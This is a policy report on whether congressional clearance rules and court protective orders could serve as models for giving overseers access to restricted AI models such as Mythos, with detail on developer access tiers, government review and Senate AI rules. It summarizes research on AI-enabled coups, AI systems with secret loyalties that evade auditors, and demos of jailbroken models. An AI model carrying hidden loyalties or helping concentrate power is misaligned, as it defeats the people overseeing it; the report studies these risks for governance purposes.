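# Security clearances and protective orders as models for giving legislatures and courts access to restricted AI

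## The question, and the terms it needs

Legislatures and courts often have to examine material that the public may not see, such as intelligence reports or a company's trade secrets, and over many years they have developed controls for doing so. They now face a new kind of restricted material, AI models that developers and the US government keep from general use. A committee aide who reads a secret report in a locked room gains information, but if she uses a model there that can find and exploit software flaws, she gains the means to break into a computer. The question is how far controls that work for the report would also work for the model, and whether the aide should have access to the model at all.

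Restricted AI models already exist. Anthropic held back the public release of its Mythos Preview model because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models while working with federal agencies to give them access to the models themselves.

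### Terms

In this report, an *overseer* is a legislature, a court or a body acting for one of them, whose task is to check a government or a company. The term includes the overseer's staff and the experts it appoints. *Restricted AI* is a model, or one capability of a model, that its developer or a government makes available only to selected users, such as Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Several other terms come from government secrecy. A *security clearance* is a finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. An aide with a Top Secret clearance still cannot open every Top Secret file. She must also have a *need to know*, which means that she needs the particular material for an assigned task. An aide who works on shipbuilding budgets has no need to know the names of informants abroad. Some classified material, which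 the US government calls Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), has access limits beyond those of its level. People must handle it in a certified facility called a SCIF, usually a room with controlled entry where readers leave their phones outside.

A *protective order* is a court order that limits who may see material disclosed in a case, how they handle it and what they may use it for. If one software company sues another for copying its code, the order may let the plaintiff's outside expert read the defendant's code but bar the plaintiff's own engineers from seeing it. A *special master* is someone a court appoints to carry out a defined task in a case and report to the judge. For example, a court might appoint a retired judge to sort through seized files and mark those that are legally privileged.

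A *review room* is a place or computer system where people can examine material but cannot freely copy or remove it. In the software case, it might be a laptop with no internet connection in the office of the defendant's lawyers. The *host* is whoever owns or runs the room, computer or account used for access, which here is the defendant's law firm. *Output review* is a check of notes, printouts, files or model answers before they leave the review room, as when the firm inspects the pages the expert wants to print.

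The one term specific to AI is *less-restricted access*, which means using a model with some of the public version's refusals or filters removed. For example, the public version might refuse to write code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's booking system, but a security tester with less-restricted access would get the code. The term does not specify where the model runs or who can read the tester's questions.

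### Four things an overseer may be given

"Access" to a model can mean several things, so people who agree that Congress should have it may have different arrangements in mind.

The most familiar form of access is documents about the model. In June 2026 four House members, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Department about its export controls on two Anthropic models. They asked about the department's legal authorities, technical evaluations, review process and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office. Such documents can show whether an agency had the power to act and followed its own procedure. They are weaker evidence of whether the technical evaluation was right, because the reader has to rely on the people who ran it.

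In a demonstration, overseers watch the model perform a task, usually one the presenter has chosen. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, attended one behind closed doors. Anthropic told its Mythos model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts, and the model did so and then repaired the flaw, according to The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026). Committee members had earlier seen demonstrations of jailbroken models, which are altered to get around their safeguards. According to News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), these showed members how such tools could enable school shootings or bombings, and one member called for guardrails afterward. Demonstrations affect legislators, but a spectator cannot tell how many earlier attempts failed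 or whether the model would do as well on a target the committee chose.

An overseer may also choose a question and have someone else run the test. For instance, a committee could ask an independent testing body to try a model against a copy of a state's voter registration software and report what it found. The committee doesn't use the model itself, so it has to trust the testers to run the test faithfully and report all the results.

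With direct use, the overseer's own staff type the prompts, see the answers and follow up on what they find. Only this arrangement gives the overseer the full capability, but others can still transfer part of it. If the answer to a committee's question is working attack code, whoever receives it can use it in an attack, no matter who typed the prompt.

### The argument for sharing

The fullest argument for letting overseers use restricted AI is in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that Forethought, an AI strategy research institute, published in April 2025. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the danger of a small group taking over a country arises when only a few people have such AI. If everyone had it, a takeover would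 still be hard, because other people could use theirs to resist.

They expect access to narrow in two ways. First, the number of leading developers may fall because costs rise (they cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027), because the first developer to automate its own research pulls ahead, or because a government merges the projects into one. Second, access may narrow inside each project. Developers will probably keep the most dangerous capabilities off the market for safety reasons, and even employees may lose full use of them, though a chief executive or head of state could demand an exemption on grounds of productivity or national security. Once AI does most of the research, fewer employees will need the best models. Withholding a dangerous model is therefore a reasonable safety measure that also helps to produce the concentration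 the paper warns about. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview, a year later, fits the prediction that developers will withhold dangerous models, but it is not evidence that anyone has used exclusive access to take power.

As a remedy, they propose sharing dangerous capabilities with a limited set of trusted outsiders, including auditors, government AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, while several parties monitor the use. They would make capabilities for strategy and other general intellectual work public where possible. Where developers do not, trusted outsiders should get the same level of access as the head of state and the project's executives. Failing that, the outsiders should at least be able to monitor use through saved logs and transcripts.

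How much Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would share depends on the capability. If strategy capabilities do not go to everyone, they want them to go to representatives of all political parties. They think military capabilities should not spread widely, though several government bodies should oversee them. Hacking capabilities should go first only to the people who secure critical systems, and more widely later. Giving the legislative aide in the locked room a hacking model is therefore close to the hardest case for their proposal, and they do not clearly endorse doing so. Courts do not appear in their lists of recipients. They mention courts as overseers of a possible centralized AI project, and as a possible check on unlawful orders to autonomous weapons.

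One reason an overseer might need to use a model, rather than just read about it, is that weaker tools may miss what stronger tools hide. The three authors worry about secret loyalties, meaning AI systems trained to serve one person while appearing to serve an institution, and they note that auditors may fail to detect these if their AI is much weaker than the developer's. Another reason is the volume of activity to review. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later newsletter post, predicts that human oversight will have trouble keeping up with the speed of AI systems, and suggests that other AI systems could examine the records they leave and flag suspicious behavior.

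That post also says that legislatures "often lack access and capacity." The access it refers to is mainly the ability to see what military, intelligence and police agencies do with AI, much of which is classified. Companies are poorly placed to provide this information, because government contracts often forbid them to retain data. Meanwhile, an executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The post's proposals include logs of government AI use, automatic alerts to congressional committees or to something like the FISA court (which reviews surveillance requests in secret), and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to examine AI in national security work. The post also calls for lawmakers and judges to use AI more, with training, custom tools and technical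 fellows. None of these proposals requires giving a legislature a restricted model. The post is good support for the view that overseers are falling behind, but it only indirectly supports having them use restricted models themselves as the remedy.

A legislature also cannot avoid the problem by writing good rules at the start. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, argues that Congress cannot anticipate every choice that goes into government AI systems, and that it would be unwise to rely on the executive's good faith. If that is right, someone has to keep checking those systems after the law has passed.

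The coup argument has a limit that Davidson himself acknowledges. In an interview, 

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described how a leader who denies opponents similarly powerful AI gains a strategic advantage over them. Asked whether exclusive access would be enough by itself for a coup, he called that "a lot less clear." He thought the leader would more likely use the AI for advice on placing loyal AI systems throughout the government and the military. The case for sharing access does not depend on the threat of a coup, since an agency that understands its tools much better than its overseers do can mislead them in ordinary ways. But preventing a more ordinary harm justifies taking less risk.

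### The objection

Developers restrict a model because every added user is another route by which a capability can escape or do harm. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* explains that Anthropic's gated release of Mythos was meant to keep the model from bad actors while key companies used it to patch their own systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a letter in which lawmakers told the White House of growing concern that adversaries could steal or copy such systems, but also asked it to expand trusted access to advanced cyber models.

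Theft can take more than one form. An aide who uses a model through an account on the developer's servers never holds the model's files, so they can't be stolen from her. But someone who steals her password can use the model until the developer notices, and someone who collects enough of its answers may be able to train an imitation. Misuse is harder to spot than theft because defenders and attackers begin with the same work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a person has to find a vulnerability to patch it.

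The risk of a serious incident grows with the number of users. If each user independently had a 1 percent chance per year of causing one (an invented figure), the chance of at least one incident in a year among *n* users would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for ten users and 63 percent for a hundred. This is a strong reason not to give every legislative office an account. It is a weaker reason to refuse five named specialists, particularly when many company employees already have access to the model, although congressional staff may be more attractive targets than the average engineer.

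Partisan abuse is a worry specific to legislatures, whose members compete with one another for office. A model good at strategy or persuasion would be as useful in a campaign as in an inquiry. The coup report proposes forbidding government AI to serve partisan interests and giving several parties access. That would prevent one party from monopolizing the model, but rivals could still use it against each other.

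The overseer itself is also in danger. The risks of government AI adoption listed in Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* include exploitation that subverts independent government action. A committee that investigates a developer using the developer's own model depends on that developer for its tools, and the model might perform worse or give misleading answers on the questions that matter to the investigation. One answer, in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), is public AI infrastructure that would give states and citizens their own capabilities. This would reduce dependence on companies, but a legislature would still depend on the executive if an executive agency ran the infrastructure.

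### Two tests

The objection and the argument for sharing lead to two tests, which apply equally to a locked reading room and an AI account.

The first test is whether the controls contained the material, meaning that only people the rules allowed had it, and they used it only for permitted purposes. A leak to a newspaper is a failure, and so is a lawyer's use of a rival's source code to advise a client on an unrelated product. A leak may become public, but a quiet theft may never be discovered, so a clean record is some evidence of containment but not proof.

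The second is whether the overseer could still do its job independently. It must be able to choose what to examine, bring people who understand the material, and reach a finding and report it to those it serves without permission from the body it is checking. Access that looks generous can still fail this test, for example when the host decides which files to load or which notes may leave the room.

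The tests can conflict. A log of every prompt helps a host catch an aide who misuses a model. But if the host is also the agency under investigation, it can learn from the same log what the committee suspects.

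## Who could use restricted AI in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave their strongest hacking capabilities mainly to organizations that defend important software. Parts of the executive branch also sought access, and the government sometimes decided who else could have it. Neither company mentioned a legislature or a court among the users in its announcements. The Senate's own security officials also had not authorized some AI tools that any business could buy.

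### How developers restrict a capability

The simplest method is to choose the users one by one. In April 2026, under a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to find and repair flaws in their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

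In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the members' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic admitted these organizations because of what they had to defend, whereas a congressional committee might have wanted access to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Among Anthropic's priorities for future members, the closest match to such a committee was "safety testers."

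Also in June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a less capable model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted for approved users. Glasswing members got it without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still on. A developer can therefore lift safeguards for an outsider in one field and keep them in others.

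More than 95 percent of Fable sessions never switched to the weaker model, according to early data in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Those sessions came from Anthropic's customers, but much of a legislature's work is similar office work, such as comparing contracts or drafting questions for a hearing. The public version should be about as good as the restricted one for that work. The difference matters when an overseer wants to test a claim about hacking or dangerous biology. A later pair, Fable 5.2 (public) and Mythos 5.2 (restricted), follows the same pattern. They scored 74.6 and 75.3 percent, respectively, on a test of scientific research tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

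OpenAI uses filters outside its models to screen requests about cybersecurity, and it also trains the models themselves to refuse some of them. In August 2026 the company introduced two levels of access for approved security workers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on a set of hacking requests that the company chose for being advanced. The general model completed 1.5 percent of the requests with its filters on and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Daybreak Blue helps more with everyday defensive work that the filters would interrupt. Still, a committee that negotiated for "the model without its filters" might find that the model refused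 nearly everything the committee wanted to test.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September. The company judged that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to make the model widely available but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and later include Daybreak Blue users. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access program, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

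A developer can also put the model inside a product that does one job. Since August, business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 in Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests fixes, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

In all these methods, the developer makes the first decision. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the result as a new center of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities.

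### What Anthropic asks of applicants

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for access. The program now has three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move to the highest.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
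| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individual applicants to show a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. Organizations must supply their legal name, address and registration number and describe their security work. For the two higher tiers, they must also attest that they have background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and phishing-resistant logins. For a security clearance, the government judges each person itself, whereas Anthropic relies partly on the employer's word. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

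Government red teams, whose staff attack systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does, can apply. They must name their leader, give evidence of their skill and confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. That condition makes sense for a hospital that hires testers, but it could let a body under inspection block its overseer's tests. If a Senate committee wanted to know whether Mythos could break into an agency's payroll system, the agency could withhold approval because it controls the system. The committee could try the model on a copy instead, but it would probably need the agency's help to build one.

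Anthropic's terms do not exclude legislatures. The House's cybersecurity staff could plausibly qualify for Defense Access, since they have a network to protect. Oversight of someone else's systems fits the terms less easily. In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic warned that organizations whose main business is not defense might be ineligible. It also said it would be more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and listed the risk that someone could compel an organization to share its access. The list was gone from the page by early December, though Anthropic may still apply the same criteria.

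Approved users also accept monitoring. Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse (the standard period for Mythos models is 30 days), and its staff may review conversations that automated systems flag. Anthropic promises not to train new models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Those terms may be enough for a bank, but a committee investigating Anthropic would be leaving a record of its questions with the company. Some customers are already exempt from retention, and a planned alternative would let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control, with automated monitoring still running. That would reduce the problem, but Anthropic could still narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it saw a violation of its policies.

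Between October and early December, Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 to the program, shortened its target for Defense Access decisions from seven business days to two days, and began accepting applications for some defensive products built on its models, but it did not add a category for overseers.

### The executive branch

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." They also had to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine such models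 for up to 30 days before release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) stresses that participation is voluntary.

Ten days after the signing, the government used a different power, an export control directive, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The four House members questioned these controls in their letter to the Commerce Department. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations with the government's approval. During those weeks, a user needed the consent of both the developer and the executive branch. If an overseer had relied on Mythos to investigate the executive branch, that branch could have cut off its access.

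De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government has good reason to review powerful models before release but objects to the discretion it kept. She wrote in August that roughly 100 organizations had been approved for access without published selection criteria, and that the process seemed to depend on government pressure and companies' reluctance to resist it. She proposed publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review while keeping the test methods classified, as export-control rules have long done for encryption and computer hardware.

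Officials finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of reviews or say which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive." The secrecy makes it harder for an overseer to rely on someone else's tests. This was already becoming harder in June, when the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to stop issuing public reports of its assessments, as De Mooy noted.

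The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, which was online by early November. The refusal is evidence of secrecy toward the public, but it does not establish what the administration would tell a congressional committee, which has other ways to ask for information, such as closed briefings and subpoenas.

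Many agencies wanted to use restricted AI in their work, which is different from testing a model before release. In an April 14 email, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told Cabinet departments that the White House budget office was setting up protections so that they could begin using Mythos. The email, described in The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI*, gave no date, did not firmly promise access, and mentioned potentially releasing "a modified version" of the model. The Treasury had already been seeking Mythos to find flaws in its own software.

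Eight weeks later, agency technology leaders still lacked clear direction from the White House on how to get and use the model, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*. Some officials had early briefings and tests, while others who wanted Mythos for routine defense were waiting for permission from within the executive branch. Access therefore did not divide simply between the executive branch and Congress.

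### Congress and its own rules

Senate staff could use three AI chat tools at no cost to their offices: Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. The sergeant at arms, who oversees the Senate's cybersecurity, had not authorized more capable "agentic" tools such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which can carry out a series of computer tasks on their own. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, a September 2026 report, took these details from a message to Senate staff. The same rules bar AI platforms from independently accessing Senate drives, shared folders or email.

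These rules are separate from the limits on Mythos or Astra. Codex and Claude Code are commercial products, and the Senate's own sergeant at arms kept them from staff. Anthropic decides first who can use Mythos, and the government may also have a say. Even if Anthropic admitted a Senate team, the team might still need the sergeant at arms to approve the tool. People who want Congress to have restricted AI have to deal with both the Senate's rules and the outside limits on access, and the Senate can change only its own rules by itself.

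Critics of the Senate rules disagree about the reason for them. Daniel Schuman, who directs the nonpartisan American Governance Institute, told NPR that tools able to send data elsewhere are a significant risk, but he attributed the delay more to the sergeant at arms, who he said fears blame if something goes wrong and so has an incentive to slow most things down. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry policy group, called security objections largely a pretext, since large companies with sensitive customer data already use these tools. His comparison omits that a senator's files may contain complaints from whistleblowers or plans for an investigation, and that leaking them could help the body the Senate is checking.

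A spokesperson for the Senate rules committee said offices should have AI tools with adequate security checks. A staffer told NPR that officials were vetting advanced tools for specific uses, but no one offered a timeline. Meanwhile, some offices adopted AI on their own. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio said his office had an AI staffer called Albert that did research. His office did not explain what powered it or whether it complied with the rules. Moreno hoped the Senate would let offices connect outside systems to the Senate's own in 2027.

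The House has different rules, administered by its Chief Administrative Officer. A House staffer told NPR that the chamber had approved tools from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for particular uses. The staffer spoke anonymously and the administrative office did not immediately comment, so it is unclear whether those approvals cover agentic tools. An approved Anthropic product would not give the House access to Mythos.

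### What members of Congress have seen

On June 26, 2026, Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, reported a demonstration of Mythos to House members. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) quotes the story at length. The account of Mythos emptying bank accounts comes from Representative Garbarino's interview with Punchbowl. In the quoted remarks, he does not explain whether the bank was real or simulated, or how much help the model had. Raw Story presents a plan for kidnapping a lawmaker as part of Anthropic's demonstration, but the Punchbowl sentence it quotes attributes that plan to "one unspecified model."

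Garbarino came away believing that about 95 percent of his colleagues did not understand what was happening with AI. He said that Anthropic, not the committee, gave the model its instructions.

### Courts, and what remains unknown

In these events, courts judge disputes about AI. In March 2026 Anthropic won a court order blocking a ban on government use of its technology, after the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain threat in a dispute over AI safeguards. The Freedom of Information Act lawsuit over the testing framework was another such dispute. Judges don't need to run a model to decide whether a ban is lawful or a document is public.

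Suppose the parties to a case disagreed about what a restricted model could do, and the court appointed a security firm to examine the defendant's software with Mythos. Under Anthropic's terms, the firm would need separate approval to do security work for a customer, and it would probably have to apply as a "managed service," in which the firm's staff run the model and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. If Anthropic treated the court as the customer, the judge would get the expert's report but could not question the model or see its raw answers.

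The companies' disclosures do not make clear whether any legislature or court used a restricted model in 2026. Anthropic has not named most Glasswing members in its announcements, and OpenAI would not identify Astra's testers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the testers included "the U.S. government," which could mean a single executive agency or, less probably, an office that works for Congress.

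## Congress: clearances for staff and rules for members

Congress has handled classified documents for decades under controls it shares with the executive branch. Executive agencies decide whether a congressional aide can have a clearance, each chamber limits how many aides may apply, and members need no clearance. The system gets secret documents to people who oversee secret programs, but it has left many members to judge the most sensitive material without expert help. There is little public data on how often leaks occur or how long people wait.

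### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a representative wants the cybersecurity aide in her personal office to read a Top Secret report on foreign hackers. *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, sets out the rules. She first decides that the aide's position requires a clearance, then writes on official letterhead to the House Sergeant at Arms, who oversees the chamber's security office. A senator would write to the Director of Senate Security. The aide cannot apply on his own. Once his boss has made the request, he has 30 days to complete the paperwork, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, an early 2020 guide by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

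The executive branch then investigates the aide and decides whether to grant the clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations. Officials judge the results under 13 headings, which include foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. A single problem does not automatically disqualify the aide, because officials also consider how recent it is, whether it keeps recurring and what reduces the risk. A rejected aide can appeal, but usually only within the same agency, and courts generally do not review the outcome, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). The Sergeant at Arms may help with the appeal but cannot make it on the aide's behalf. Congress therefore picks the candidate, but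 the executive branch can reject that person, a power that the Supreme Court described in broad terms in its 1988 Egan decision.

If the aide passes, he signs a nondisclosure agreement, takes the House secrecy oath and attends a security briefing before he reads anything. He must also need to know what is in the report. Congressional rules let his own office decide whether he does, but the executive branch says that decision belongs to the agency that produced the information, according to POGO. If the agency has not yet handed over the report, it can prevail in practice by withholding it.

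The aide has to read the report where it is stored, because the House may keep Top Secret material only in a SCIF. The Senate allows approved safes and vaults, but nobody may store Top Secret material or discuss anything above Secret in a senator's personal office. Senate policy also forbids sending classified information over open phone lines or personal computers. When Congress stores the report itself, the aide can return to a difficult passage without asking the agency for another appointment.

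If the aide carries a page home by mistake, the House Sergeant at Arms investigates. The member who employs him typically imposes the penalty, which can range from a written reprimand to the loss of his clearance and his job. In the Senate, the security office investigates. For an unintentional breach, it recommends a penalty to the aide's employer or refers the case to the Ethics Committee. It may refer a deliberate breach to the Ethics Committee, the Justice Department or both. The weakness is that an employer may have to punish a leak that helped the employer politically, although a prosecutor can still bring charges.

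### How many aides, and who asks for them

The main limits are as follows.

| | Representative's personal office | Senator's personal office | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who requests clearances | The representative | The senator | The chair |
| Cleared staff | Two | Two, or three with certain committee seats | Tied to positions the chair selects |
| SCI access | None | One aide, since a change announced in 2021 | Available to committee staff |
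| Interim clearances | None | None | None |

House policy is to keep clearances to "the absolute minimum required for the conduct of official House business." Personal staff cannot hold access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and an aide who splits his time between a committee and a representative counts as personal staff. The House won't process clearance requests for a retiring member's staff during the member's last year.

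A senator gets the third aide by sitting on Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, or either of the Appropriations subcommittees that fund defense and foreign operations. Senators may also have one cleared system administrator and one cleared fellow or detailee (someone on loan from an executive agency). A senator who needs more can ask the majority or minority leader for a waiver. These limits come from a November 2020 Senate manual. A year later, Senate leaders opened SCI access to one aide per senator. That aide was to be in addition to the existing allocations, according to The Hill's *Senators' personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021).

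Committee staff often do the detailed work of oversight. In both chambers, the committee chair decides which staff positions need a clearance and sends the request. The chair normally belongs to the majority party, so a minority investigator needs a political opponent to request his clearance. A chair could abuse this power by leaving the minority with too few cleared staff to check the majority's reading of a document. The Congressional Research Service does not report any chair doing so, but it also describes no procedure for the minority to make the request itself.

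The Senate Intelligence Committee has partly solved this problem. Under a resolution that the Senate passed 79 to 6 in 2004, included in POGO's collection of legislative materials, each committee member of either party chooses one committee employee as a personal representative. These employees must meet the committee's clearance requirements, and they have the same access to records as its other staff, as the chair and vice chair determine. Members of the House Intelligence Committee have no equivalent, and had asked without success for cleared aides in their own offices, according to First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021). If a developer gave a committee five accounts on a restricted AI model, following the Senate's arrangement would be better than letting the chair hand out all five.

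### Why members are exempt

Members of Congress do not go through a background investigation to see classified information. The Constitution sets the qualifications for serving in Congress, and adding another, such as a clearance, would require an amendment. A federal statute also exempts members, the president and federal judges from the clearance rules. By tradition, the government considers people who hold constitutional offices trustworthy enough for access. Members still have to show a need to know. An agency might brief the committee that oversees a secret satellite program but refuse a member who is merely curious about it.

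Some members have wanted stricter rules. In 2006, Representative Steve Buyer proposed requiring clearances for anyone on the House Intelligence Committee or the subcommittee that funds defense. He cited Randy Cunningham, a member of both, who had recently been convicted of taking bribes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearances Proposed for Some House Members* objected that Congress had no vetting service of its own, so the plan would effectively let the executive branch approve or reject members of the committees that oversee it.

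Congress could try to avoid that by running the investigations itself. In *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*, an earlier edition of the research service's report, Kaiser (2011) listed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the chambers' security offices as possible investigators, and party leaders or a special panel as possible decision-makers. Supporters thought vetting might reduce leaks and make agencies more willing to share information. But even an internal process could produce a damaging file on a member, which colleagues or prosecutors might obtain, and it would divide elected legislators into two classes. Buyer's bill did not specify who would investigate or decide. Cunningham's conviction is good evidence that winning an election does not make someone trustworthy, but the objection about who would do the vetting remains.

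The House protects classified information partly through an oath, which every member, officer and employee has had to swear since 1995 before getting access. They swear not to disclose classified information received in House service, except as the House or its rules authorize. The House can authorize disclosure without the president's permission, so the oath does not give an agency a veto over publication. Neither the Senate nor its committees require a secrecy oath from senators, although cleared Senate staff must sign nondisclosure agreements. A 1993 attempt to impose an oath on members and staff in both chambers failed.

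The Constitution also limits what the other branches can do to a member who reveals a secret. Under its Speech or Debate Clause, members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. The clause is mainly meant to protect the legislature's independence from prosecutors and judges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017).

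The best-known test of the Speech or Debate Clause began in 1971, when Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in the public record. The press also reported that he had arranged for private publication. A grand jury subpoenaed one of his aides, and Gravel went to court to block the subpoena. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the clause protects an aide for acts that it would protect if the senator did them himself. It covered the subcommittee meeting but not the private publishing deal. By the same reasoning, a senator might be protected when describing an AI model's dangerous answer at a hearing, but would have a much weaker claim to protection if he used the answer to break into a computer.

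A chamber can still punish its own members. Senate rules allow censure or removal from a committee for disclosing classified information, according to The Intercept (2014). It interviewed former Senator Mike Gravel when he was urging Senator Mark Udall to publish the Senate's report on CIA torture. Gravel thought senators were deterred most by what their colleagues would think, and that Udall, who had just lost his seat, no longer had to worry about that. If he was right, the controls on members are weakest just before they leave office.

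### Briefings that staff cannot attend

Some information goes to so few members that clearing more staff would make no difference. The executive branch normally tells the full House and Senate intelligence committees about covert operations. In certain urgent or extraordinary cases, the law lets it tell only the "Gang of Eight": the Speaker, the House minority leader, the Senate majority and minority leaders, and the top member of each party on each intelligence committee. For other very sensitive intelligence work, it may by custom tell only the four committee leaders, the "Four Corners." Half of each group comes from the minority party in its chamber, so both parties receive the information.

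These groups protect secrets by excluding nearly everyone who could help evaluate the information. Kaiser reported that members had been unable to share what they learned with their full committees. Some may have had to wait to tell their committee that a briefing had taken place, or been forbidden to tell it at all. In 2010 Congress changed the law to allow more communication between the groups and the committees. The White House had threatened a veto, arguing that the changes would harm a long tradition of cooperation over intelligence, but the president signed the bill.

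Larger briefings can exclude staff too. After a US strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, senators attended classified briefings where most could not bring an expert aide. The Trump administration had claimed that Soleimani was planning imminent attacks on US embassies. According to Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*, Senator Chris Murphy and eight colleagues then wrote to the acting director of national intelligence to ask for a classified briefing on that claim.

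A senator in that position can question the officials, ask for the underlying documents, press for another briefing or vote against funding. She can also look for a colleague on the right committee whose staff have SCI access. But she cannot describe the intelligence to an aide who lacks that access and ask whether it makes sense. If an official said that intercepted messages proved an attack was near, an aide who had worked on Iran might know that similar messages had led to false alarms before. The senator would have to notice the problem herself, while the officials could have spent days preparing with their own specialists.

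Committee rules create similar differences among members. When a representative from outside the House Intelligence Committee asks to see its files, the chair consults the senior minority member and can then refuse, allow only a briefing, or grant partial or full access. The committee also decides whether the representative may bring cleared staff or take notes, and the executive branch can ask it to limit access. The House Armed Services Committee has a rule meant to ensure that any representative who asks can see its classified material. The Senate Intelligence Committee keeps a written record of what it gives to other committees and senators, which would help trace a leak but does not restrict access.

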